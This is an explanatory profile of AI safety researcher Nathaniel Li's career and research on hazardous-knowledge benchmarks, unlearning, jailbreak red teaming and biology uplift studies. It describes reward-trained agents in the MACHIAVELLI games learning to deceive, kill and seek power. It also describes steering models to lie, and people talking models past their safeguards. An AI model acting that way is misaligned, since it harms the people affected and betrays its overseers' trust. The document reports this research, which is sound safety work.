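# Nathaniel Li: career and research on AI safety

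## Who is Nathaniel Li, and where has Li worked?

Nathaniel Li is an AI safety researcher who builds tests of whether AI models could help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon. Li studied computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and worked at the Center for AI Safety and then at the data company Scale AI. As of 2026, Li is a contact author of the safety reports Meta publishes on its Muse models.

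Most of this work concerns language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and respond to text. It relies mainly on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. The main concern is dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate work and the making of weapons. For example, a method for reconstructing a virus in the laboratory can help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe AI itself as dual-use, like gene editing and nuclear energy.

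That paper is Li's best-known work. It introduced WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge useful in making weapons, and RMU, a method for removing such knowledge from a model. AI developers now run tests like WMDP before they release a model. Li now works at Meta, whose *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) lists Li as one of two contacts. The report gives scores on WMDP and on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), another benchmark Li worked on.

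### From Berkeley to Meta

On a personal website, Li describes the current job as "frontier risk evaluations" at Scale AI, which means testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities. Before that, Li was "an early researcher and technical writer" at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks, and studied at Berkeley. The site doesn't give dates or name a degree.

Li's earliest paper with Hendrycks came out in April 2023. The WMDP paper, from March 2024, lists Li at both the Center for AI Safety and Berkeley, so the research and the university affiliation overlapped. WMDP was a collaboration with Scale AI. Summer Yue of Scale was one of its joint second authors, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, advised the project with Hendrycks. By August 2024, Li was first author of a paper that listed Yue last and did not include Hendrycks. This fits a move to Scale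 in the spring or summer of 2024, though a list of co-authors is weaker evidence than an employment date.

Li seems to have left Scale AI by October 2025. Li's website still listed Scale as the present employer as late as March 2026, but it was out of date by then. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, October 2025) marks Li's part as "Work done while at Scale AI". It marks Yue, Julian Michael and Zifan Wang the same way, but not Udari Madhushani Sehwag, another author from Scale, so the mark seems to identify people who had left. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) uses a similar note in place of an employer for Li, Michael and Zifan Wang.

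There is a clue about the earlier limit too. Li's website includes the VCT paper of April 2025 but not the October one, which suggests that Li last revised it somewhere between the two, with Scale still the current job. If so, Li left Scale between April and October 2025. (Li may of course have added a paper without touching the introduction.)

Neither paper names a new employer. The first Muse Spark report, which Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) dates to April 28, lists Yue as its only contact. The June 3 report gives a Meta email address for Li, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), from five weeks later, lists Li as the only contact. Li was probably at Meta before June. An automated news listing, PulseAugur's *Meta releases Muse Spark LLM after safety and risk assessment*, names Li as ninth author on a later posting of the April report. If the listing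 is right, Li helped assess the first Muse Spark model and joined Meta between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

The likely background to the move is Meta's June 2025 agreement to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI (O'Brien, 2025). Scale had become known for hiring people to label data for AI developers and later moved into testing language models. It stayed independent, but Alexandr Wang left for Meta and took a small group of employees with him. Wang became Meta's first Chief AI Officer and leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to the company profile *Alexandr Wang*. That division combined Meta's existing AI teams with a new laboratory for its next generation of models (Fortune, 2025).

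Several of Li's closest colleagues made the same move:

- Yue, Scale's vice president of research, joined in July 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025). The digest garbles Yue's name, but the Muse reports confirm that Yue is at Meta.
- Zifan Wang has worked there since September 2025, according to the profile The Org's *Zifan Wang*.
- Michael, who until recently headed Scale's Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab, now works on AI safety and evaluation at Meta.

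The move looks much like a research group changing employers. But Li has given no public reason for it, and the colleagues' dates don't establish Li's.

### Supervisors, mentors and co-authors

Li thanks Hendrycks and Yue as supervisors and names five mentors: Alexander Pan, Cristina Menghini, Julian Michael, Steven Basart and Zifan Wang. Three other researchers, Andy Zou, Long Phan and Mantas Mazeika, are frequent co-authors. The table shows where these ten people overlap with Li. Its author lists come from the papers, Li's website and the *Nathaniel Li* entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography.

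| Paper | Date | Li's place | Supervisors, mentors and frequent co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACHIAVELLI: harmful conduct in text games | April 2023 | 4th of 10 | Pan, Zou, Basart, Hendrycks |
| Representation Engineering: reading and altering a model's internal states | October 2023 | 12th of 21 | Zou, Phan, Pan, Mazeika, Zifan Wang, Basart, Hendrycks |
| HarmBench: comparing attacks on safeguards | February 2024 | 8th of 12 | Mazeika, Phan, Zou, Zifan Wang, Basart, Hendrycks |
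| WMDP: knowledge useful in making weapons | March 2024 | Joint first, with Pan | Pan, Yue, Phan, Zou, Mazeika, Zifan Wang, Basart, Hendrycks |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks: people talking models out of their safeguards | August 2024 | 1st of 9 | Zifan Wang, Menghini, Yue |
| Humanity's Last Exam: very hard expert questions | January 2025 | 4th, one of four equal lead authors | Phan, Mazeika, Yue, Hendrycks |
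| VCT: practical problems in virology laboratories | April 2025 | 4th of 9 | Phan, Hendrycks |
| Biology models and the recovery of filtered knowledge | October 2025 | 3rd of 13 | Michael, Yue, Hendrycks, Zifan Wang, Mazeika |
| Novices doing biology tasks with language models | February 2026 | 6th of 19 | Zifan Wang, Michael |

Hendrycks is on seven of the nine papers, including several from Li's time at Scale, so their collaboration continued after Li changed employers. Pan, Zou and Basart aren't on any of the papers after WMDP, which is the first to include Yue. The row for Humanity's Last Exam may be incomplete because Li's website leaves out 633 of its authors.

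In machine learning papers, the people who did most of the work are usually listed first and the senior researchers who guided it last. WMDP labels Li and Pan "first co-authors" and Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang "equal advising". It's fair, then, to credit Li with a leading role in WMDP and the jailbreak study, and a shared one in Humanity's Last Exam. Li is twelfth of 21 authors on Representation Engineering, so we can infer that Li contributed, but not whether the contribution was code, experiments or writing. We also can't infer from author order that Li holds every view in a jointly written paper.

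### The first paper: MACHIAVELLI

The earliest paper in the table is *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023), by Alexander Pan, Jun Shern Chan, Andy Zou and colleagues, with Li as fourth author. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted it for an oral presentation. The paper is about agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. Developers often train an agent by rewarding it for success. If lying or stealing is an effective way to succeed, the agent may well learn to do so. The paper's benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, measures how often this happens.

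Its test environment is a collection of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games, in which the player reads a passage and picks one of several actions, which leads to the next passage. *BELLS* (2024), a later framework for testing safeguards, reports a total of 572,322 annotated scenes. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, describe a scene from the game *Cliffhanger*. A masked enemy has a rifle trained on the player when a friend appears and distracts him. The player can shoot the enemy, grab the rifle or kick his legs away. Because the game rewards eliminating this enemy, an agent that pursues only reward has an incentive to shoot.

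The labels attached to the scenes cover three kinds of harm. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, set out how the scoring works:

- **Ethical violations** come in thirteen types, among them deception, killing, stealing and spying. An agent's score is the number of scenes in a playthrough in which it commits one.
- **Power-seeking** adds up four quantities over a playthrough: physical energy, money, social influence and influence over other characters' well-being. The benchmark then averages the sum over many playthroughs.
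- **Disutility** counts the scenes in which the agent's action leaves other characters worse off.

All three are scored relative to an agent that picks its actions at random, whose score is set at 100. A score of 150 means 50% more harm than the random agent causes.

Pan and colleagues then compared agents that pursued reward alone with agents steered towards better conduct. The basic reward-seeking agent learns to estimate a value Q(s, a), the reward it can expect from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and favours actions with high values. To steer it, the researchers added an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on everyday moral judgements that scores each available action for harmfulness. When the harm score f(s, a) passes a threshold γ, the agent's estimate drops by a penalty λ:

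Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ, if f(s, a) > γ

Otherwise the estimate doesn't change. The agent can still choose a harmful action, but only if the extra reward it expects outweighs the penalty. The second kind of agent was a language model, GPT-4, which read each scene and chose an action. The only steering here was a written instruction to be kind, not to lie or steal, and not to seek power.

Both methods helped. Swoboda and Lauwaert report that, in the 2023 results, the agent with a conscience behaved better on ten of the thirteen types of violation and worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. They suggest that the conscience's training data didn't clearly label white lies and omissions as wrong. GPT-4 with the ethical instruction improved on everything except deception, where it was slightly worse. The best-behaved language-model agent was one the researchers had also told to ignore the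 game's achievements, which is some evidence that the two goals conflict.

Mujtaba and colleagues measured the trade-off in a later rerun. They trained new agents on ten of the games, chosen because they covered a wide range of violations, and used a small open model, Llama 2 7B, in place of GPT-4. They scaled points to the total available in each game. These figures come from their rerun, not the 2023 paper.

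| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for reward | 29.67 | 162.05 | 163.67 | 176.62 |
| Trained for reward, with conscience | 27.65 | 105.70 | 106.31 | 106.26 |
| Language model | 12.84 | 103.58 | 100.96 | 97.89 |
| Language model, with ethical instruction | 12.39 | 96.98 | 99.35 | 100.61 |

Training for reward more than doubled the agent's points and raised its violations by 62% compared with random play. The conscience then removed about nine-tenths of that increase while lowering the agent's points by only 7%, which is a surprisingly good trade-off. But the agent still committed about 6% more violations than random play, which itself does plenty of harm in these games. Mujtaba and colleagues also tried their own method, which steers an already trained agent away from one type of violation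 at a time. At full strength it cut killing to about half the random rate, but average points fell to 11.9, roughly what random play earns.

The language-model rows deserve less weight because both versions scored barely above chance. We can learn little from them about how a capable language model would trade success against good conduct. GPT-4 played much better than Llama 2 7B, and the agents of 2026 are far stronger than either.

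Some of the trade-off also comes from the games themselves. One achievement, "Kill a Wish", requires the player to be very mean to a child, and a detective story may call for some trespassing, so steering can't make an agent earn those rewards innocently. Steering can also shift agents from one kind of violation to another. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents away from one violation, killing and physical harm tended to move in the opposite direction from deception and spying, probably because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in these games. This may be part of why the original conscience made deception worse, although in the rerun it reduced deception from 142 to 98. An agent that lies to a guard instead of killing him has arguably improved, but its total number of violations is the same.

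## How did Li and colleagues measure hazardous knowledge and try to remove it?

The MACHIAVELLI researchers steered agents with penalties and written instructions. In October 2023 several of them, including Li, published representation engineering, a way of steering language models through their internal representations. A few months later it became the starting point for removing hazardous knowledge from models.

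### Representation engineering

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. These numbers are the model's activations. A list of numbers also marks a point in space, so a concept such as honesty might correspond to a direction in that space. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, looked for the honesty direction in three steps:

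1. They ran the same statements through a model twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest, and recorded the activations.
2. They subtracted one set of activations from the other. The statements were identical, so the differences came from the instruction.
3. They calculated the direction along which these differences varied most, which they called the reading vector, *v*.

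To score new text for honesty, they multiplied its activations by the matching entries of *v* and added up the results. The method typically needs only 5 to 128 examples. On new examples, the score distinguished honest from dishonest instructions more than 90% of the time.

The same vector can also change the model's behavior. Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations made a model answer truthfully even when instructed to lie. Subtracting it made the model answer falsely, and it placed the world's highest mountain in the United States. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, adding the vector raised the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 35.9% to 42.4%. A variant that computes a new vector for each question reached 54.0% but took over three times as much computing. Asking the model to be truthful hadn't helped, so it apparently contained information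 about the right answers that its responses didn't reflect.

Zou and colleagues also returned to MACHIAVELLI, training a similar adjustment into a smaller Llama 2 model. Over 30 games, the model's power-seeking score fell from 106.2 to 100.0 and its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5. These reductions are modest, but its points hardly changed.

A direction can reflect associations with a concept as well as the concept itself. The immorality reading also rose at the words "use the gun" in harmless text, so a high reading is weak evidence of bad intent.

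### WMDP: a public stand-in for dangerous knowledge

By early 2024, governments and the largest AI developers were building private tests for hazardous capabilities, each covering only a few specific routes to a weapon. Outside researchers therefore had no common way to check whether they had made models safer. But a public test of weapons knowledge could help someone make a weapon.

WMDP avoids this problem by using a proxy. Experts in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity wrote questions about knowledge closely related to the most dangerous material but safer to publish. Li and colleagues assumed that a model that lost this knowledge would also lose the more dangerous knowledge, and they tested this with a private set of especially hazardous biology questions. Unlearning based on the public material also lowered scores on the private set, which is decent evidence for the proxy.

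Each item has one question and four possible answers. Here is an invented, harmless example of the format:

> A baker's sourdough rises much more slowly in January than in July, although the recipe is the same. What is the most likely cause?
>
> A. Winter flour has no starch
> B. Yeast ferments more slowly in a cool kitchen, so the dough produces less gas per hour
> C. Salt is stronger in winter
> D. The oven is too hot

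The correct answer is B. The model's answer is whichever of the four letters it rates most probable, and it doesn't have to explain its choice. Guessing would score 25% on average.

The benchmark has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The biology questions cover subjects such as virology, bioterrorism and the genetic engineering of viruses. The chemistry questions cover the steps from obtaining materials to deploying a weapon. The cybersecurity questions follow the stages of an attack, and about three-fifths are about finding software weaknesses or preparing to exploit them.

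Before release, the team dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question, because most of the concerns were about those subjects. Outside lawyers helped the team check the benchmark against US export controls. The first release had 4,157 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement. The current version has 489 fewer, and about half of those cut were in biology.

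Models can answer some WMDP questions through test-taking skill rather than the knowledge the benchmark is meant to measure. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. They also showed three language models the answer choices without the questions and removed the questions that the models could still guess, which left 868 of the 1,273 biology questions. A model could therefore score in the forties on the full set without knowing any biology, and higher scores probably overstate what a model knows.

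Li and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They drew many biology questions from open-access papers that models had probably seen in training, so a model may have memorised an answer without understanding it. Multiple-choice questions also don't measure whether a model would give someone useful help over a long project. A fixed set of questions goes out of date as threats change.

A more basic objection is that would-be attackers mainly lack equipment and materials, so testing for knowledge misses the main obstacle. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken the other obstacles, and that some knowledge helps people get past them. This is reasonable, but it doesn't tell us how much danger a given score represents. More modestly, they suggest that a score above some threshold could trigger fuller testing, including attempts by biosecurity experts to obtain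 harmful output.

### RMU: scrambling how a model processes hazardous text

WMDP's second purpose is to test unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows selected knowledge but keeps the rest. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. If the model lacks the knowledge, users gain little by getting past a refusal. Developers could still give approved scientists access to the original model.

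The paper's unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on activations. It has four steps:

1. Collect hazardous text and ordinary text. For biology, the hazardous text consisted of papers behind the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, it came from the code-sharing site GitHub. The ordinary text was a collection of Wikipedia articles. The WMDP questions themselves play no part in the training.
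2. Keep an unchanged copy of the model for reference.
3. Choose one layer, usually an early one, and a random direction *u* of length 1. Multiply *u* by a number *c* to get a target point, *c·u*, which stays fixed throughout.
4. Train the model so that its activations on hazardous text move towards the target, while those on ordinary text stay close to the reference copy's.

Training minimises a single quantity, the loss, which is averaged over the words in the text:

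L = ‖h_hazardous − c·u‖² + α‖h_ordinary − h_original‖²

The first term is the squared distance between the activations on hazardous text and the target. The second is the squared distance between the activations on ordinary text and their original values, and α sets the weight of this second term.

Suppose a layer had two activations per word instead of thousands. A hazardous word gives the activations (1, 2), *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10, so the target is (6, 8). The first term is then (1 − 6)² + (2 − 8)² = 25 + 36 = 61. If the activation for an ordinary word has drifted by 0.1, the second term is α = 100 times 0.1², or 1, for a total of 62. The easiest way to lower this total is to move the hazardous word's activations towards (6, 8). Shifting the activations for all words wouldn't work, because a drift of 1 on ordinary text would add 100.

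The target is also much larger than the original activation, with a length of 10 compared with about 2.2. Later layers have difficulty processing activations this large. In one test, a model treated with RMU answered hazardous prompts with gibberish.

The first version of the paper used a more complicated method called CUT, which was closer to representation engineering. CUT pushed activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding of the subject. Li and colleagues then found that the benefit came from making the activations larger, regardless of direction. The method worked just as well when they replaced the novice direction with a random one. RMU therefore doesn't need to find a concept inside the model, even though it grew out of representation engineering.

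They tried RMU on three open language models to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. They left out chemistry because they weren't sure the benefits of unlearning it would outweigh the damage to the models' other abilities. They used MMLU, a general knowledge test with 57 subjects, to check what else the models lost. The table shows the percentages of correct answers before and after RMU.

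| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
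| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Yi-34B lost almost nine-tenths of its advantage over guessing on the biology questions, while its MMLU score fell by only two points. Earlier unlearning methods did far worse. The best of the three that the team tried on Zephyr-7B left it at 43.8% on WMDP biology, lowered its MMLU score by seven points and badly damaged its ability to hold a conversation.

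### What RMU damages, and what it leaves behind

RMU seriously reduced the models' performance in related subjects, which is not apparent from the overall MMLU score. Two of the three models fell to the level of guessing on virology, and all three lost at least 20 points on computer security. MMLU's questions on these subjects are introductory, so RMU removed harmless knowledge that students and professionals need.

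The likely reason is that the ordinary text came from general Wikipedia articles, which contain little information about where hazardous virology ends and useful virology begins. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better without them. The problem also occurred outside weapons topics. When they used RMU to remove knowledge of international and professional law from Zephyr-7B, its score on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

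This matters most in cybersecurity, where defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. Li and colleagues argue that biology is better suited to unlearning because some of the hazardous knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, is of little use for defence. The virology scores suggest that RMU can't yet separate hazardous knowledge from useful knowledge even in biology.

It's also unclear whether RMU removes knowledge or only suppresses it. As evidence of removal, the team reported that simple classifiers trained to pick out the right answers from the treated models' activations did only slightly better than chance. But RMU changes just three layers, and the team conceded that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". In further tests, the team and other researchers recovered much of the supposedly removed knowledge.

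The scores give another reason to suspect suppression. Someone who knew no biology could get 46% on WMDP biology by picking the longest answers, yet the treated models scored only 31% to 34%. RMU may therefore disrupt a model's handling of the questions as well as its memory of the facts. (The original models may not have used the longest-answer shortcut, so this is suggestive at best.)

A WMDP score close to guessing can't establish that a model's hazardous knowledge is gone, because a later method lowers the score without removing anything from the model's weights, the stored numbers that hold what it learned in training. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a way to redirect Zephyr-7B's activations while it runs, leaving the weights unchanged. The model's score on WMDP cybersecurity fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, and its MMLU score fell by less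 than a point. Both results are slightly better than RMU's.

Researchers still use WMDP widely to test unlearning. *ICCU* (2026) explains that one advantage is that ordinary models already have the relevant knowledge, so researchers don't have to teach it first. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026) calls WMDP the standard benchmark for hazardous knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that existing unlearning methods are open to attack, prone to serious side effects and hard to evaluate.

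### Filtering the training data instead

Another option is to stop a model from ever learning the material. Li later worked on a study of this approach in biology models. The most thorough public test on language models is by O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

Their filter builds on WMDP. A language model listed key terms from the 24,453 biology documents that Li and colleagues had collected for unlearning. The filter then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. The strict version deleted all of these documents, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. A milder version used a classifier to determine whether to delete some of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch,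 some on filtered data and some on the full data.

The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the biology test that never shows all four answers together. On multiple-choice questions, they did somewhat better than models treated with circuit breaking, a technique that, like RMU, disrupts activations on harmful text. This is roughly what we'd expect if the filtered models didn't know the subject, because they could still compare the options and make a sensible guess.

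The filtered models also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability, but their test of harmless biology left out virology and medical genomics because these overlap with WMDP. So we don't know whether filtering preserves knowledge of the subject that RMU damaged most.

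Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies, such as through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences stopped every attack. Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour, since other studies found that removing toxic text from the training data could make models easier to manipulate.

The largest uncertainty is whether the results hold at larger scale, since the models in this study were small and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one reached about 50% on WMDP biology. By August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their own training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

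## What did Li's later studies find about safeguards and about AI help with biology?

Besides unlearning and filtering, developers rely on refusals. They check these by red teaming, which means trying to obtain harmful output. Li worked on two red-teaming studies in 2024.

### Attacks on safeguards

By early 2024, researchers had published many automated ways to get past a model's refusals, but nobody could tell which worked best. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers. Even changing how much text the model produced before scoring could shift an attack's success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench offered a common test, with one list of 510 harmful behaviours and one way of scoring.

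The team compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. No attack worked well on every model, and no defence worked against every attack. Larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones.

Li's first-author study at Scale AI, from August 2024, found that defences that held against automated attacks failed against people who conversed with the model over several turns. Developers have since replaced the models tested in both studies, but the findings are still a reason to ask who or what attacked a safeguard when a developer reports that it works.

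### Humanity's Last Exam

By the start of 2025, leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a much harder replacement, *Humanity's Last Exam*. Li was one of the paper's four lead authors, and *Nature* later published it.

Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Experts whose questions were accepted could also become co-authors, which is why the author list is so long. Each question needed one clear answer that people couldn't quickly look up. One question was how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers barred questions about weapons of mass destruction.

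Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it, and the organisers rejected questions that the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models answered incorrectly. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve these questions, and organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set, which now has 2,500.

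This process guaranteed low scores at first, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. The best model on the full set, OpenAI's o1, got 8.0%. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, got 13.4%, but only on the questions without images. The models also often gave wrong answers with high stated confidence.

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Progress was a little slower. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on a different reasoning test, reported a top score of about 38% on the public leaderboard in early 2026. That was still nearly five times o1's score from about a year earlier.

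Phan and colleagues write that a very high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but not the ability to do research independently.

### VCT: knowledge that isn't in the textbook

VCT is closer to the work that worries biosecurity experts. It tests whether a model can identify what went wrong in a virology experiment, which requires "fundamental, tacit, and visual knowledge", according to Li's website.

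Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to write down or teach because it comes from experience. Jia, Bostock and Mak described several kinds in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* in October 2026. Some is expert judgement that a scientist could put into words but usually hasn't. Some is muscle memory, such as a steady hand with a pipette, and some exists only in the shared habits of a team. Some is visual, such as telling from a cell's appearance whether it is healthy. A written test with images can cover much of the judgement but not the muscle memory.

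Guessing works less well on VCT than on WMDP. Each VCT question has 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones. Someone guessing at random would get a question with four statements right about one time in sixteen, and a longer question less often.

The experts answered questions in their own specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each one and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They scored about 22% on average. The leading model, OpenAI's o3, did better than 94% of them, as the evaluation organisation METR (2026) also notes. This is striking because specialists with internet access should have had the advantage on problems from their own field.

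VCT therefore weakens the argument that language models can provide only textbook knowledge. It doesn't show that a beginner could use a model's advice, because experts wrote the questions and described each problem in the right technical terms, whereas a beginner may not know which details matter.

### Can developers rely on filtering for biological models?

AI models that learn from genetic sequences instead of ordinary text also raise concerns. Scientists use them to study how genes and proteins work, and many are open-weight, so anyone can download and alter them. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, hoped to make misuse harder by training it without the sequences of viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms.

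Wei and colleagues, including Li, tested how well this precaution worked. They checked how well the model predicted viral sequences, whether it could rank mutations by their effects, and whether its activations contained information about how deadly a virus was. For the last two, they compared the model's predictions with published laboratory measurements.

Filtering was a weak defence on its own. Further training could restore some of the missing ability, and even before that training, the model's activations contained some relevant information. Wei and colleagues concluded that developers shouldn't rely on filtering alone.

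These results look worse for filtering than those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered language models resisted retraining for much longer. But the two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different kinds of model on different abilities, and O'Brien and colleagues also recommend filtering as one part of a wider strategy. A filter that works for text may not work as well for genetic sequences.

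Wei and colleagues tested only Evo 2, and their data on deadliness covered only influenza A in mice. The model's predictions about mutations also remained poor, with a correlation below 0.2 with the laboratory results (1 would be a perfect match). The researchers say their findings don't show a present real-world threat.

### How much do language models help novices?

All of these benchmarks test a model by itself. The important measure for misuse is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than without one. Zhang and colleagues, again including Li, measured this in a study published in February 2026. They gave novices difficult biology tasks and compared those who could use language models with those who had only the internet.

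The study had two groups of participants, with a different design for each:

- **Ten people, mostly without a science or engineering background**, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Their subjects included English, film and psychology, although one was studying computer science. Each person alternated between working with models and working without them, so the researchers could compare people with themselves.
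- **Forty-seven people with a science or engineering background** who could program in Python did the long coding tasks. Each person typically did one task, either with models or without.

Participants with access could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare the answers. The tasks came from eight sets:

| Task set | Subject | Tasks | Time limit for each |
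|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Problems in virology laboratories | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Laboratory techniques and calculations | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Research skills, such as reading figures and papers | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 18 | 4 hours |
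| World Class Biology | Research problems with short answers | 20 | 6 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Coding tasks, such as controlling simulated laboratory equipment | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | One long problem in several stages | 1 | 13 hours |

In the main result, after statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% for novices without models to just over 17% for novices with them. This is a large improvement, about three and a half times, but novices with models still got most of the answers wrong. The reported figure is 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 seems to be one too, since the odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) rose roughly fourfold.

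Models helped novices on seven of the eight task sets. On VCT, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, and on the pathogen test from 10.4% to 41.3%. The exception was Long-Form Virology, where novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%. Everyone doing that task received the scientific paper describing the method they needed, so a model had less to add. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

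#### Comparison with experts and with models alone

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the task sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three. On VCT, the novices with models scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts scored higher on the molecular biology test, with 32.5% against 25.3%.

However, experts had at most half an hour for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on these tests. The results are therefore good evidence that a novice with a model and plenty of time can match a hurried expert on written questions, but weaker evidence that models make novices as capable as experts.

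The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the assisted novices' score. On LAB-Bench, they scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for assisted novices. About 83% of assisted novices tried to check the models' answers. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some of the checking may have led people to reject correct answers.

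Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception. Novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants found the exact questions for this test online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data early, so the result is weak evidence that people and models work better together.

#### How far can we trust the result?

The study was small. Ten people did six of the eight task sets, and a different ten might have shown noticeably more or less uplift. Most questions were assigned to two people each, and those from Humanity's Last Exam to only one. Some participants also had experience testing language models.

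Participants knew whether they had access to a model, because there is no convincing placebo for one. Those without access may have expected to fail and tried less hard. Most of the people doing written tasks were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for right answers, which gave them little reason to cheat but may also have made them less persistent. Someone planning an attack might be far more determined.

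Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, but only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. The age of the models matters more now, because those of late 2026 are much stronger than the 2025 models the study tested.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, which suggests that refusals were rarely a serious obstacle. The figure comes mainly from an automated analysis of participants' written comments, so it may include people who didn't mention a problem but never obtained dangerous help.

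The researchers suggest that plausible but misleading answers might deter attackers better than refusals, because a refusal prompts people to look elsewhere. The drawback is that legitimate scientists could receive the same misleading answers.

### What happened in the laboratory?

The largest limit is that every task took place on a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), working without Li, tested novices in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The models were much the same as in the novice study, with some of their safeguards switched off.

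Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to find out themselves which methods and materials to use. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) succeeded. Models seemed to help with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

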